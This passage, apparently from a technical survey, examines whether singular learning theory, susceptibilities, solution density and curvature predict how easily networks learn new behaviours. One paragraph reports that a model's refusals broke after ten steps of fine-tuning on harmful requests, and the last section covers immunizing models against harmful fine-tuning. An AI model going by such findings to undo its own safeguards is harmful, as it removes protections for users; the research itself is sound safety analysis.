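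Nobody knows the true local learning coefficient for ordinary networks, so Lau and colleagues only compare estimates made under the same conditions. In the image classifier ResNet18, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate and improved accuracy on new images, even where the training loss had fallen to zero.

One weakness of the estimate is that the tether makes it depend on a cut-off the experimenter chooses. In a direction with curvature h, the tether reduces the contribution from ½ to ½ × nβh/(nβh + γ). With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 10, a direction with curvature 1 adds 0.495, one with curvature 0.01 adds 0.25, and one with curvature 0.0001 adds 0.005. The estimate is then roughly half the number of directions with curvature above the cut-off, γ/nβ.

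The estimate also depends on the sampler's step size. Steps that are too small hardly move the weights, which gives an estimate near zero, and steps that are too large make the sampler unstable. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues changed only γ and the step size for one trained network, and the estimate varied by orders of magnitude. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the sampler is not guaranteed to converge and that tuning it can be resource-intensive. It offers an exact method instead, which works for models with two parameters.

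These effects are easy to mistake for real features of the landscape. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 and got estimates well below half the number of coefficients, especially when the inputs covered a narrow range. Two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, which rules out the paper's explanation that different coefficients give the same function on a narrow range. More likely, the sampler could not detect the curvature. The 500 data points can constrain at most 500 coefficients, and for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 the hundredth power is below 10⁻³⁰.

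The volume law applies only at a minimum, and training often stops before reaching one. If the loss at a checkpoint still has a gradient g, the samples drift downhill and the estimate can become negative. For a linear loss, the estimate would be −(nβ‖g‖)²/γ. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the tethered region around each checkpoint as a small Bayesian model. This allows comparisons along a training run, but the estimate then depends on the tether as well as the landscape, and is no longer the exponent in the volume law.

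### Comparing two known solutions

Bayesian learning gives every set of weights a probability instead of settling on one. Apart from a prior, that probability is proportional to exp(−nL(w)), where n is the number of examples. Adding this quantity up over a region and taking the negative logarithm gives the region's free energy. For a region around a solution with loss L, Watanabe showed that it is approximately

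F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lower free energy is more probable. A region can have lower free energy because its solution fits the data better or because it has more good weights around that solution. The loss term grows faster with n, so the region with the better fit is always more probable once n is large enough.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 20, and solution B has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 60. With 10,000 examples, the free energies are about 1,184 for A and 1,453 for B, so A is far more probable. With 100,000 examples, they are about 10,230 and 9,691, so B is far more probable. The free energies are equal when 0.01n = 40 log n, at about 43,000 examples. If the two losses were equal, A would be more probable at any large n.

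We can only make this comparison once someone has found both solutions and measured their losses and coefficients. We can't use the formula to find out what other solutions exist. It also doesn't include the distance between A and B or the loss at points between them, so we can't use it to estimate how long a network at A would take to reach B. And n is the number of examples, so training for longer on a fixed dataset doesn't change it.

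### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but not for gradient descent. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says that experiments have confirmed the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its connection to ordinary training is a conjecture.

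The main reason to expect a connection is that small random batches make gradient descent noisy, so it resembles the sampler described above. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) derives where such noise would take a network that already has zero loss. In the earlier example, w₁²w₂², weights that start on the w₁ axis away from the origin lie in a valley whose width is proportional to 1/|w₁|, so it widens towards the origin. Random motion pulls the weights towards the wider part with a strength of 1/|w₁|. This pull grows as they approach the origin, and they stay there once they reach it. In general, the motion leads to regions with a smaller λ, or with the same λ and a larger multiplicity.

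Larsson's result assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, a learning rate close to zero and a loss smoother than that of ReLU networks. It identifies a candidate for the limiting motion without proving that the process converges to it. Even if the result held for real networks, it would describe only where they drift while training continues on the old data. Training a new behaviour uses a new loss, which changes the set of weights with zero loss.

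In grokking, a network memorises its training data early and only much later begins to get new examples right. Lakkapragada tested whether free energy predicts the length of this delay, using an idea from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, in which the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy barrier. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, using 40 per cent of the possible pairs, and 168 of them grokked. Among those, the relation between the delay and the change in free energy was consistent with the hypothesis, but the fit was poor. A second test used 60 very small networks that go through several abrupt changes in training. The direction of the trend depended on how the changes were detected, and Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive.

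Even a close fit would not have been a forecast, because the calculation uses the network's loss and λ after grokking and leaves out the 332 runs that never grokked. It also uses the wrong quantity for an Arrhenius law, which depends on the height of the barrier between start and finish, not on the difference between them. Burning paper releases a lot of energy, for example, but paper doesn't catch fire at room temperature because the barrier is too high. Lakkapragada lists measuring the barrier as future work.

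Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for λ on the same kind of task, addition modulo a prime p, using two-layer networks with K hidden units that square their input. They found that λ lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK at a memorising solution and equals ½K(3p − 1) at a typical generalising solution.

They present grokking as a move from a memorising basin with a higher λ to a generalising basin with a lower one, but these formulas do not establish that. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, as in their main experiment, λ is between about 2,800 and 27,100 for memorising and about 80,900 for generalising, the reverse of the order they describe. The two values are hard to compare because the memorising formula holds the first layer fixed and counts only the second layer's weights. The generalising value would also be lower if the network used fewer distinct hidden units than it has, and would fall below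 27,100 if it used no more than 343.

Their measurements support the account better. Averaged over 100 runs, the estimated λ rose to a peak before the network began to generalise and fell as its accuracy on new examples improved, although the estimate used only training data. The trace of the Hessian followed nearly the same path until the network had generalised, then rose while λ kept falling. A peak in λ might therefore be an early sign that a network is about to generalise on the task it is already learning, though the trace, which takes less compute to estimate, was much the same guide during the transition.

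### Why one number cannot name a behaviour

You can't tell from the local learning coefficient λ which new behaviours a network could learn, or how far away they are in weight space. Suppose a network has three weights, all currently zero, and its loss is ½w₁². The other two weights don't affect the loss, so λ is 1/2. One new behaviour requires w₂ = 1 and another requires w₃ = 100. Both are compatible with the old behaviour, but the second is a hundred times as far away. λ depends only on the current loss, so it would still be 1/2 if these distances were different or neither behaviour existed.

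Like the flatness measures, λ depends only on the current loss, so it can't rank new behaviours by distance for any network. A change in λ during training can't rank them either. It can show that something in the network has reorganised, but finding out what the network has learned takes a separate investigation.

Computing λ on data for the new behaviour does not solve the problem either, because the volume law holds only at a minimum of the target loss, and a network that hasn't learned the behaviour isn't at one. The next section covers a version of free energy that avoids this requirement by counting nearby weights that do the new task.

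### How parts of a network respond to new data

Susceptibilities use the same sampling method but do depend on the new data. They measure how one part of a network would respond to a small change in what it is trained on. The part might be an attention head, a component that lets a language model draw on earlier words. We hold all other weights fixed, sample the part's weights near their trained values, and record φ, the rise in loss. The average of φ shows how freely the part can vary. If we then mix a small share h of one kind of example into the data, the susceptibility is

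χ = (1/nβ) × d(average of φ)/dh = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where ℓ is the loss on the added example and L is the loss on the original data. The covariance on the right means that one set of samples gives the susceptibility to every example we care to test, with no retraining.

For example, suppose the part is a single weight with L = ½w² and nβ = 1. An example with ℓ = 2w², four times as steep as the average, has a susceptibility of −1.5, so adding it would constrain the weight more tightly. An example whose loss does not depend on the weight has a susceptibility of +0.5, so adding it would loosen that constraint.

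A network has one λ for its current data but a list of susceptibilities for each example. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped words in context by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a small language model, and found 510 groups that people could interpret, such as common linguistic patterns. About half matched features that a different method had found inside a related model. The words in each group also stayed clustered when the susceptibilities came from models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

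If χ is the table of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the data shifts the averages by χ dh. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) start from a desired shift and solve for the smallest change in the data that would produce it.

Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit, a pair of attention mechanisms, called heads, that continue repeated text. After "the cat" appears once, a model with this circuit predicts "cat" the next time "the" appears. They retrained a language model with three million weights, multiplying the influence of the words most closely tied to the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four runs for each setting. The circuit almost never formed at 0. It formed earlier and was stronger at 4, often with three of the relevant heads instead of the usual one or two.

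In their second experiment, they steered training between two solutions. They trained small networks to judge whether a string of brackets is properly nested, as "(())" is and "))((" is not. The training data contained no badly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the two counts. On the strings left out of training, the score is close to 1 for a network that checks nesting and close to 0 for one that only compares counts.

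Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and found two kinds of string that affected the solutions differently. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end, and adding them should raise λ for the nesting solution. "Almost equal" strings miss an equal count by one pair and mostly have closing brackets running ahead of opening ones. Adding these should raise λ for the counting solution. Both rules reject both kinds of string, so neither addition is evidence for one rule over the other. Wang and Murfet trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

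| Training data | Effect on λ | Mean score on the left-out strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | Fell for both, and more for nesting | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" strings worked as planned, and all 100 networks learned to count. The "almost equal" strings pushed training towards nesting, as intended, but λ fell for both solutions, whereas Wang and Murfet had expected it to rise for counting. They suggest the change in the data was too large for a calculation that is exact only for tiny changes.

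With 100 networks per dataset, the evidence that the data affects the outcome is convincing, but the role of λ is less certain. The only fault in an "almost nested" string is its count, so these strings may simply have helped the networks learn to count. The method also assumes that gradient descent reaches the solutions Bayesian learning would favour, which Wang and Murfet describe as a hypothesis.

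Two further limits make the experiment less useful for predicting which behaviours are close. Wang and Murfet needed trained examples of both solutions before they could choose the data, and they trained every new network from scratch. Their results show that small changes in data can determine which of two known solutions a network finds, but not how much further training would turn a network that counts into one that checks nesting.

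### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023), a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that a low λ does not in general indicate a simple function. Which functions have a low λ depends on how a model's weights translate into functions, and a model can be built so that complicated functions have the lowest λ. Some introductions to singular learning theory do link a low λ to simple functions, and simple functions to good performance on new data. If Skalse is right, a low λ alone does not show that the function at the bottom of a basin is simple.

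Skalse's example is a polynomial with 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

Many functions fit a single data point at (1, 1), including the constant 1 and x⁴. Skalse says x⁴ has the lower λ because more of the weights around it can change without changing the function.

The example does not work as stated. If the data cover at least five values of x, λ is 5/2 for every polynomial in the model, because the data fix all five coefficients and each contributes 1/2. Only the multiplicity differs, and it slightly favours the constant. With only the single data point, λ is 1/2 at every solution.

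The general point still holds, because there is a simpler model in which the more complicated function has the lower λ, as Skalse wanted. The model is f(x) = (1 − w²)x², with a single weight w. If the true function is zero, the solutions are w = 1 and w = −1, where the loss is quadratic and λ is 1/2. If the true function is x², the solution is w = 0, where the loss is proportional to w⁴ and λ is 1/4.

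In the discussion below the post, Daniel Murfet, a co-author of both the LLC and the Patterning papers, accepted the general point. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with far more weights than it seems to need can generalise at all, but it does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Murfet also agreed that some introductory posts had left readers with the wrong impression, and said that the theory's current value is in understanding abrupt changes in training and the structure that emerges from them.

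Another commenter defended more of the theory, calling the polynomial unrepresentative because its weights can trade off against each other in the same way everywhere. In a neural network, some of these trade-offs are possible only at particular solutions, and the commenter expects simpler functions to allow more of them. Skalse thought this was probably true of neural networks, but replied that it is a fact about their design and not a consequence of the theory.

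*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* disputes Skalse's claim that the theory leaves out how weights map to functions, because λ depends on that mapping. The theory also predicts that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data approaches λ/n. But Foré acknowledged that deep learning researchers mostly want to know about networks trained by gradient descent on limited data.

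A later post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, raises the separate problem that the volume law may only apply with far more data than anyone has. A small change to the loss can remove an exact singularity. For example, adding 0.0001w² to the loss w⁴ changes λ from 1/4 to 1/2, but the volume still scales as if λ were 1/4 until ε falls below about 10⁻⁸. In a network with millions of weights, many such small terms could add up. The post argues that for networks that learn modular addition, the free energy comes mainly from the combined behaviour of many neurons rather than from any single singular point.

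Its author still values the measurements, especially the work on susceptibilities, because averages and covariances over nearby weights are meaningful whether or not the volume law applies. On this reading, an estimate of λ measures how much room there is around a solution at the level of loss the sampler explores.

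## How many nearby weights already do a new task

The local learning coefficient (LLC) reflects how many weights near a solution also have low loss on the current task. To study a new behaviour, we can look at the same neighbourhood but measure the loss on the new task instead. If many small changes to the weights already produce the new behaviour, training should find one easily. Researchers have estimated the number of such changes with an integral over the neighbourhood and, more directly, by adding random noise to the weights and testing the resulting networks.

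### Downstream free energy

Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, define the downstream free energy of a checkpoint w* as

F_new = −log ∫ exp(−m L_new(w)) φ(w) dw

The integral covers all weights within a chosen distance of w*, with the last layer held fixed. L_new is the target loss minus the error no model could avoid, and m is the number of examples of the new task. The prior φ sets how much each set of weights counts before any data arrive. The factor exp(−m L_new) is 1 for weights that do the new task perfectly and close to zero for weights that do it badly. The integral is therefore a soft count of good weights, and a low free energy means there are many.

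For example, suppose a network has one weight, now at 0, and we count every value between −1 and 1 equally. The target loss is ½(w − t)², and there are 100 examples. If t is 0.5, a perfect solution is within range and the free energy is about 2.1. If t is 2, the best weight in range is 1, and the free energy is about 55. So this measure depends on the new task. But the free energy is also about 2.1 if t is 0.1, because a solution's distance from the checkpoint matters only in whether it falls within the chosen radius.

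For large m, the approximation from the previous section gives

F_new ≈ m L_new(w_new) + λ_new log m

Here w_new is the best set of weights in the neighbourhood, and λ_new is the LLC of the target loss there. Because λ_new is defined at w_new, the checkpoint doesn't have to be at a minimum of the target loss. The neighbourhood's radius can still affect the result. In the example with t = 2, the best weight is on the boundary, where the loss still slopes, so λ_new is 1 instead of the usual 1/2.

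### A bound that needs no new data

The downstream free energy requires data for the new task, which a developer may not have during pretraining. Munn and Wei therefore derive an upper bound from the pretraining data:

L_new(w_new) + λ_new (log m)/m ≤ M L_old(w*) + D + λ_old (log m)/m

L_old is the pretraining loss and λ_old is its LLC. M is the largest ratio of an example's frequency in the new data to its frequency in the pretraining data. For example, if 1 per cent of the pretraining images were birds and the new data contain only the same kinds of bird image, M is 100. D depends on the two datasets and is the same for every checkpoint.

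The bound requires M to be finite, so pretraining must have included every kind of example in the new task. It also assumes that λ_new is no larger than λ_old, which nobody can check without the new data.

Another weakness of the proof is that it multiplies by M a quantity that can be negative for individual examples. This is safe if the two datasets differ only in how common each input is, but it can fail if the labels also differ. Suppose the pretraining labels are A and B in equal numbers, the new labels are all B, and a model with one weight gives B a probability of 0.4 − w². The best checkpoint is w = 0 and both LLCs are 1/2, so the LLC terms cancel. M is 2, and the rest of the bound comes to 0.73, but the loss on the new task is 0.92, which exceeds the bound.

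Where the bound does hold, it suggests choosing the checkpoint with the lowest value of mM L_old + λ_old log m. A checkpoint with a worse pretraining loss can then be the better choice if its LLC is low enough, which happens when

m / log m < (difference in LLC) / (M × difference in loss)

For example, suppose checkpoint A's pretraining loss is 0.01 lower than checkpoint B's, but its LLC is 50 higher. If M is 10, the rule ranks B higher for new tasks with up to about 4,200 examples. If M is 100, it ranks B higher only up to about 280 examples. Pretraining loss matters more when the new task has more data or when its data look less like the pretraining data.

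An upper bound may not rank checkpoints correctly, though. If the bounds for two checkpoints are 5 and 8, the true values could still be 4 and 2. The rule might still help a developer choose between checkpoints. But for a given m and M, a checkpoint gets the same score for every new task, so the rule can't show which of two behaviours is closer to that checkpoint.

### The test on image classifiers

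Munn and Wei pretrained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 64 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-FS, a dataset of small photographs. They produced 85 checkpoints, using 17 settings of learning rate, batch size and momentum with five random seeds each. They estimated each checkpoint's pretraining free energy in much the same way as the LLC, by sampling nearby weights and averaging their loss.

They then gave each network a new last layer and trained it for 100 steps on classes it had not seen. One test used 20 new classes with 480 training images each. The other used many small tasks, each with five classes and five images per class. In both tests, they used a method they call limited fine-tuning, in which the rest of the network learns far more slowly than the new layer.

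The table gives the correlation of each pretraining measure with accuracy after fine-tuning. Geometric complexity measures how sharply a network's output varies with its input, and neural collapse measures how tightly the network clusters images of the same class.

| Pretraining measure | 20 new classes | Five images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.77 | −0.44 |
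| Neural collapse | −0.63 | −0.19 |

Free energy was the best predictor in both tests, by a wide margin when data were scarce. A second architecture, VGG-16, showed the same pattern on another image dataset. Pretraining loss helped little because it often ended at nearly the same value in every run. Fine-tuning stopped after 100 steps, so the accuracies also reflect how much a network can learn in a short time.

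The theory doesn't explain this success. The new classes never appeared in pretraining, so M is infinite by Munn and Wei's definition and the bound rules nothing out. The experiments also didn't measure downstream free energy, so they don't test whether the better checkpoints had more good weights nearby. High learning rates, small batches and high momentum may lower free energy and, separately, produce more useful features. Comparing seeds within a single setting would help test this, but the correlations pool all 85 checkpoints.

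Munn and Wei did not test language models, and they say the sampling remains difficult for networks with tens of billions of weights. Their theoretical link between free energy and accuracy also covers only Bayesian fine-tuning.

### Solution density

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, count nearby solutions in language models by trial and error. They add random noise to every weight, test the altered model, and repeat. The solution density is the share of these changes that raise the score s by at least a margin a:

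δ(a) = P[s(w + ε) ≥ s(w) + a]

Each entry of ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, which was 0.001 in their measurements.

Solution density is a version of the integral in downstream free energy with a hard threshold. If V(u) is the share of nearby weights, weighted by the prior, whose target loss is at most u, that integral equals

∫ exp(−m L_new(w)) φ(w) dw = ∫ m e^(−mu) V(u) du

with u running from zero to infinity. So the free energy averages the density over many thresholds, most of them around 1/m, while Gan and Isola pick one threshold and count everything above it equally. More examples make the free energy stricter about what counts as a solution.

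The two measures can therefore disagree. Suppose 10 per cent of the weights near network A have a target loss of 0.1, 0.01 per cent of those near network B have a loss of zero, and all other weights near either network have a loss of 1. At a threshold of 0.1, A's solution density is a thousand times B's. But with 100 examples, B has the lower free energy, 9.2 against 12.3, because its few solutions are perfect. Solution density also depends on the network's starting score, so a network that already has a perfect score has a density of zero at any positive margin, even if every nearby network is perfect too.

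Like the flatness measures, both measures depend on the scale of the weights. In the earlier one-unit network, whose output for the input 1 is ab, suppose the new task requires an output of at least 1.01. With σ at 0.001, about 16 per cent of random changes succeed from a = 10, b = 0.1, but fewer than one in a trillion succeed from a = b = 1, which computes the same function. Munn and Wei reply that normalisation layers and weight decay limit such rescaling in real networks. There is still no settled choice of noise, and *Modular Norm RandOpt* (2026) gives different groups of weights different amounts.

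### Larger models, denser neighbourhoods

Gan and Isola measured density, the share of 500 random changes to the weights that matched or beat the original score, in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, density rose from zero in the smallest model to 64 per cent in the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8 to 60 per cent. The share also rose with model size when they counted only changes that improved the score by a set margin, such as five points.

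Gan and Isola also asked whether the same weight changes help on every task. They ranked 500 changes on each of seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and chemistry, and computed the spectral discordance, which is 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings. It is 0 if all tasks rank the changes identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated on average. Discordance rose with model size, and they conclude that large models are surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists, weight settings that are each better at some tasks and worse at others.

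Discordance is weak evidence for specialists, because rankings produced by pure chance would also be unrelated and give a value near 1. Chance did affect these measurements. The models sampled their words from their predicted probabilities, so a score could change even if the weights didn't. Noise in the weights may also damage a small model's performance on every task at once, which would make its rankings agree and its discordance low, whether or not larger models have specialists nearby.

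A small experiment suggests how thickets could form. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves such as straight lines, sine waves and square waves. They then made 1,000 versions of it by adding noise to its weights, and looked for ones that continued a particular straight line well.

- Without pretraining, small changes hardly altered the network's output and none gave a good continuation. Gan and Isola compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack.
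- After pretraining on many kinds of curve, different changes produced different plausible continuations, some of them close to the line. This is the thicket.
- After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already continued the line almost perfectly, so no change could improve it much. They call this a plateau.

On this account, solutions are dense when the network has learned many behaviours but doesn't yet reliably choose the right one. Gan and Isola leave open whether the same thing causes thickets in language models.

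### Random guessing as a training method

If good solutions are common enough, guessing should work as a form of training. Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, makes 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model, scores each on 200 examples and keeps the best 50, which answer new questions by majority vote. The table compares RandOpt's accuracy, in per cent, with that of PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, when all three use the same amount of training computation. USPTO is a test in classifying chemical reactions.

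| Model and task | Before | PPO | GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, USPTO | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, GSM8K | 39.9 | 43.2 | 48.4 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Countdown | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 8.4 |

RandOpt does well for a method that uses no gradients, but it takes a vote over 50 answers to each question, while the other methods use one answer. When Gan and Isola added voting to the other methods, the accuracy of those methods on the first task rose to about 79 per cent. The third row also fits poorly with the idea of dense experts, because none of the 500 random changes had matched the smallest model's original score on GSM8K, yet a vote among altered models beat that score by 14 points.

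Much of the gain also comes from formatting. Gan and Isola examined one RandOpt run on GSM8K, using a strict checker that required the answer to follow a particular marker. The answers to 19.0 per cent of the test questions became correct only because they were now in the right format, and those to another 12.3 per cent because the model now solved a problem it had got wrong. Formatting therefore accounted for about three-fifths of the newly correct answers. Some of GRPO's gains also came from formatting.

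### Replications and a rival explanation

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reran the released code and got similar gains, then got much the same gains without changing any weights. They added a fixed random number to each token's logit, the score a language model gives every possible next token before choosing one. Each altered version therefore preferred some tokens and avoided others on every question. They selected the best 50 versions and took a vote, as in RandOpt.

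Under the original test conditions, changing the weights and changing the logits were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better in three of the other six. On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score rose from 66.6 per cent to 91.8 with altered weights and 91.6 with altered logits. An ordinary vote among 50 random answers from the unaltered model reached 92.0. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8 for that kind of vote, which made RandOpt's advantage look much larger.

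Selection mattered more for weaker models. On the same task with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary vote scored 24.9 per cent, compared with 33.2 per cent for altered weights and 40.4 per cent for altered logits. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, and discarding the worst versions of a weak model makes that more likely.

If there are real experts near the original weights, the best single altered model should also do well on new questions. Dufour and colleagues found that the best altered model on Countdown improved by 11 points on the questions used to select it, but by only 2.4 on others. On a sample of 200 new questions, the selected models averaged 69.7 per cent, randomly chosen ones 69.4 and the original 67.7. Most random changes may therefore help slightly on this task, but the selected models did barely better than randomly chosen ones.

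If 1,000 models each answered 200 questions with a true accuracy of 67 per cent, and their mistakes were independent, the highest score would be about 11 points too high by luck alone. Altered copies of one model share many mistakes, so this false gain is smaller in practice.

In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) independently ran RandOpt with 1,000 random changes and found a similar pattern. The table gives the accuracy of the original model and of the best single altered model, averaged over five runs.

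| Qwen2.5 model and task | Selection questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, GSM8K | 57.1 → 61.4 | 43.8 → 44.0 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 → 79.3 | 61.5 → 66.1 |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 58.0 → 63.3 | 41.0 → 39.8 |
| 3B, Countdown | 12.5 → 26.2 | 15.5 → 18.9 |

Some of these improvements carried over to new questions, so luck doesn't explain all of them. But measuring solution density properly would require scoring every altered model on questions not used to select it, and on enough of them to tell a small gain from chance.

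A model can also score higher without gaining any skill at the task. On USPTO, a model that always gives the most common answer scores 31.9 per cent. Dufour and colleagues found that all three Qwen models they tested scored exactly 31.9 per cent after RandOpt, including one that had started at 6.3 per cent. Under Gan and Isola's definition, a change to the weights that makes a model give the same answer every time can count as a solution.

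Dufour and colleagues show that RandOpt's gains don't prove there are experts near the original weights. They don't rule out useful structure there, and their language experiments stop at models with seven billion weights, while Gan and Isola found the highest densities at 32 billion.

### Dense means easy, but rare need not mean hard

If a share p of random changes to the weights produces a behaviour, N attempts will find at least one such change with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 1 per cent, 300 attempts succeed 95 per cent of the time, provided a test can identify the changes that work. A high density of such changes therefore means that a search as simple as random sampling can easily find the behaviour.

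If many random weight changes improve a network's score on a new task, gradient descent will usually find an improvement quickly too. Suppose the score is close to linear in the weights, with a gradient of length g, and each weight is changed by independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The share of random changes that raise the score by at least a is then Φ(−a/(σg)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If this share is 16 per cent, a single step of length σ along the gradient also raises the score by about a.

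The same formula shows why low density is poor evidence about how quickly a network could learn a task. If the required improvement is ten times as large, the share falls to about 10⁻²³, which is too small for random guessing to find such weights in practice. But the gradient step needs to be only ten times as long. In a network with a billion weights, that step is still more than 3,000 times shorter than a typical random change.

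No random change to the smallest Qwen model matched its original score on GSM8K, yet GRPO raised that score by 8.5 points. A good solution can also be nearby but rare. Cendra and colleagues used the results of earlier attempts to guide a search for a single model better at Countdown. One of ten searches on the three-billion-weight model reached 34.5 per cent on new questions, while the ten averaged 19.7 per cent. Later searches did not find the region containing that best result again, even when they used the same set of possible directions.

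This matters most for unwanted behaviours, where low solution density could be mistaken for a sign of safety. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused every harmful request in their test with noise of up to 0.001 per weight, so they detected no nearby weights that comply. But ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests was enough to break down its refusals.

Measuring density also takes a lot of compute. Testing 500 weight changes on 200 questions requires 100,000 answers for a single task, and still can't reliably detect solutions rarer than about one in 500. A short fine-tuning trial measures more directly how quickly a network learns the task. Gan and Isola did not compare density with the number of fine-tuning steps a task needs, so density is untested as a predictor of training distance.

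### How a flat basin can contain a thicket

Thickets seem to conflict with flat basins, where random changes to the weights don't affect a model's scores. Different amounts of noise can't fully explain the conflict. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's scores stayed steady with noise of up to about 0.001 to 0.0015 per weight, and Gan and Isola measured density at 0.001. But RandOpt uses noise of up to 0.003, and the coding score in Chen and colleagues' tests had already fallen at that level.

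A larger difference is how the two groups looked for changes. Chen and colleagues plotted scores along one random direction and rounded them to two decimal places, which hides any change smaller than half a percentage point. Even so, the coding score moved between 0.86 and 0.89 inside what they call the basin. Gan and Isola tested hundreds or thousands of directions and looked at the best. If scores vary by a point or two between directions, they can look flat along one random direction even when the best of 5,000 directions looks like a clear improvement.

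The tasks differ too. Chen and colleagues tested abilities that the model already had, such as school mathematics. Many of Gan and Isola's largest gains were on tasks where the original model did badly, often because it formatted its answers wrongly. Noise that slightly changes token probabilities can make a model use the right format without affecting its arithmetic.

Gan and Isola add that pretraining loss is an average over many tasks, so it can be flat where the losses on individual tasks are not. Suppose the losses on two tasks are 1 + w and 1 − w. Their average is 1 for every w, but any change in w helps one task and harms the other. This explains how a thicket can exist where the pretraining loss is flat, but it doesn't explain Chen and colleagues' results, because they measured each ability separately.

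Part of the conflict arises because Gan and Isola's figure of 64 per cent includes weight changes that only match the original score. A perfectly flat basin would therefore score 100 per cent without containing any improvement. Chen and colleagues found that basins also widened with model size, over the same range of Qwen2.5 models in which Gan and Isola's share rose from zero to 64 per cent. Much of that rise may therefore mean only that noise in the weights harms larger models less. Only changes that clearly improve the score, and still do so on new questions, are evidence of a thicket.

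## Curvature and the speed at which behaviours are learned or lost

Curvature limits how large a step training can take, so it bears more directly on learning speed than the number of good solutions nearby, which is a poor guide to how fast gradient descent reaches one. If the target loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, a step small enough for the steepest direction makes hardly any progress in the gentlest. The condition number measures this imbalance. Curvature also appears in theories of how fine-tuning on something new weakens an old behaviour.

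### The condition number

Near a minimum, the target loss is roughly quadratic. Its condition number κ is the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian divided by the smallest:

κ = λmax / λmin

Since each step multiplies the remaining distance along a direction with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, the best fixed learning rate shrinks it equally fast in the steepest and the gentlest direction, which requires ηλmax − 1 = 1 − ηλmin, or η = 2/(λmax + λmin). Each step then multiplies the distance in those two directions by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), ignoring sign, and every other direction shrinks faster. Cutting the distance a hundredfold therefore takes

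ln 100 / ln((κ + 1)/(κ − 1)) ≈ 2.3κ

steps. That is about 23 steps when κ is 10 and about 2,300 when κ is 1,000. When κ is 1, a single step is enough.

The estimate from κ is a worst case. If κ is 1,000 but the new behaviour requires a move only in the steepest direction, a learning rate of 1/λmax completes that move in one step. Zancato and colleagues' forecasts were good partly because they accounted for how much error lay in each pattern, which κ leaves out.

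In real networks, the loss has no curvature in many directions, which would make κ infinite. Researchers usually divide by the smallest nonzero eigenvalue instead, and the result depends on what they count as zero. Away from a minimum, some curvatures are negative and the formula no longer applies.

### Making some data slow to learn

If a high condition number slows training, a developer might raise it on purpose for harmful data. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, try to do this while keeping the number low for the model's original task. They analyse linear probing, in which the user freezes the network's features and trains only a linear classifier on top of them. If the features are themselves a linear function θ of the inputs and the loss is the squared error, the classifier's Hessian is, up to a constant,

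H = θᵀKθ, with K = XᵀX

where each row of X is one input. Both tasks share θ but have different inputs, so a change in θ can even out the curvature for one task and stretch it for the other.

Suppose K is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1 for the original task and 1 and 100 for the harmful one. Both tasks have a condition number κ of 100, so each takes about 230 steps. If θ shrinks the first feature to a tenth of its size, both entries for the original task become 1, and training takes one step. The entries for the harmful task become 0.01 and 100, so κ rises to 10,000 and training takes about 23,000 steps.

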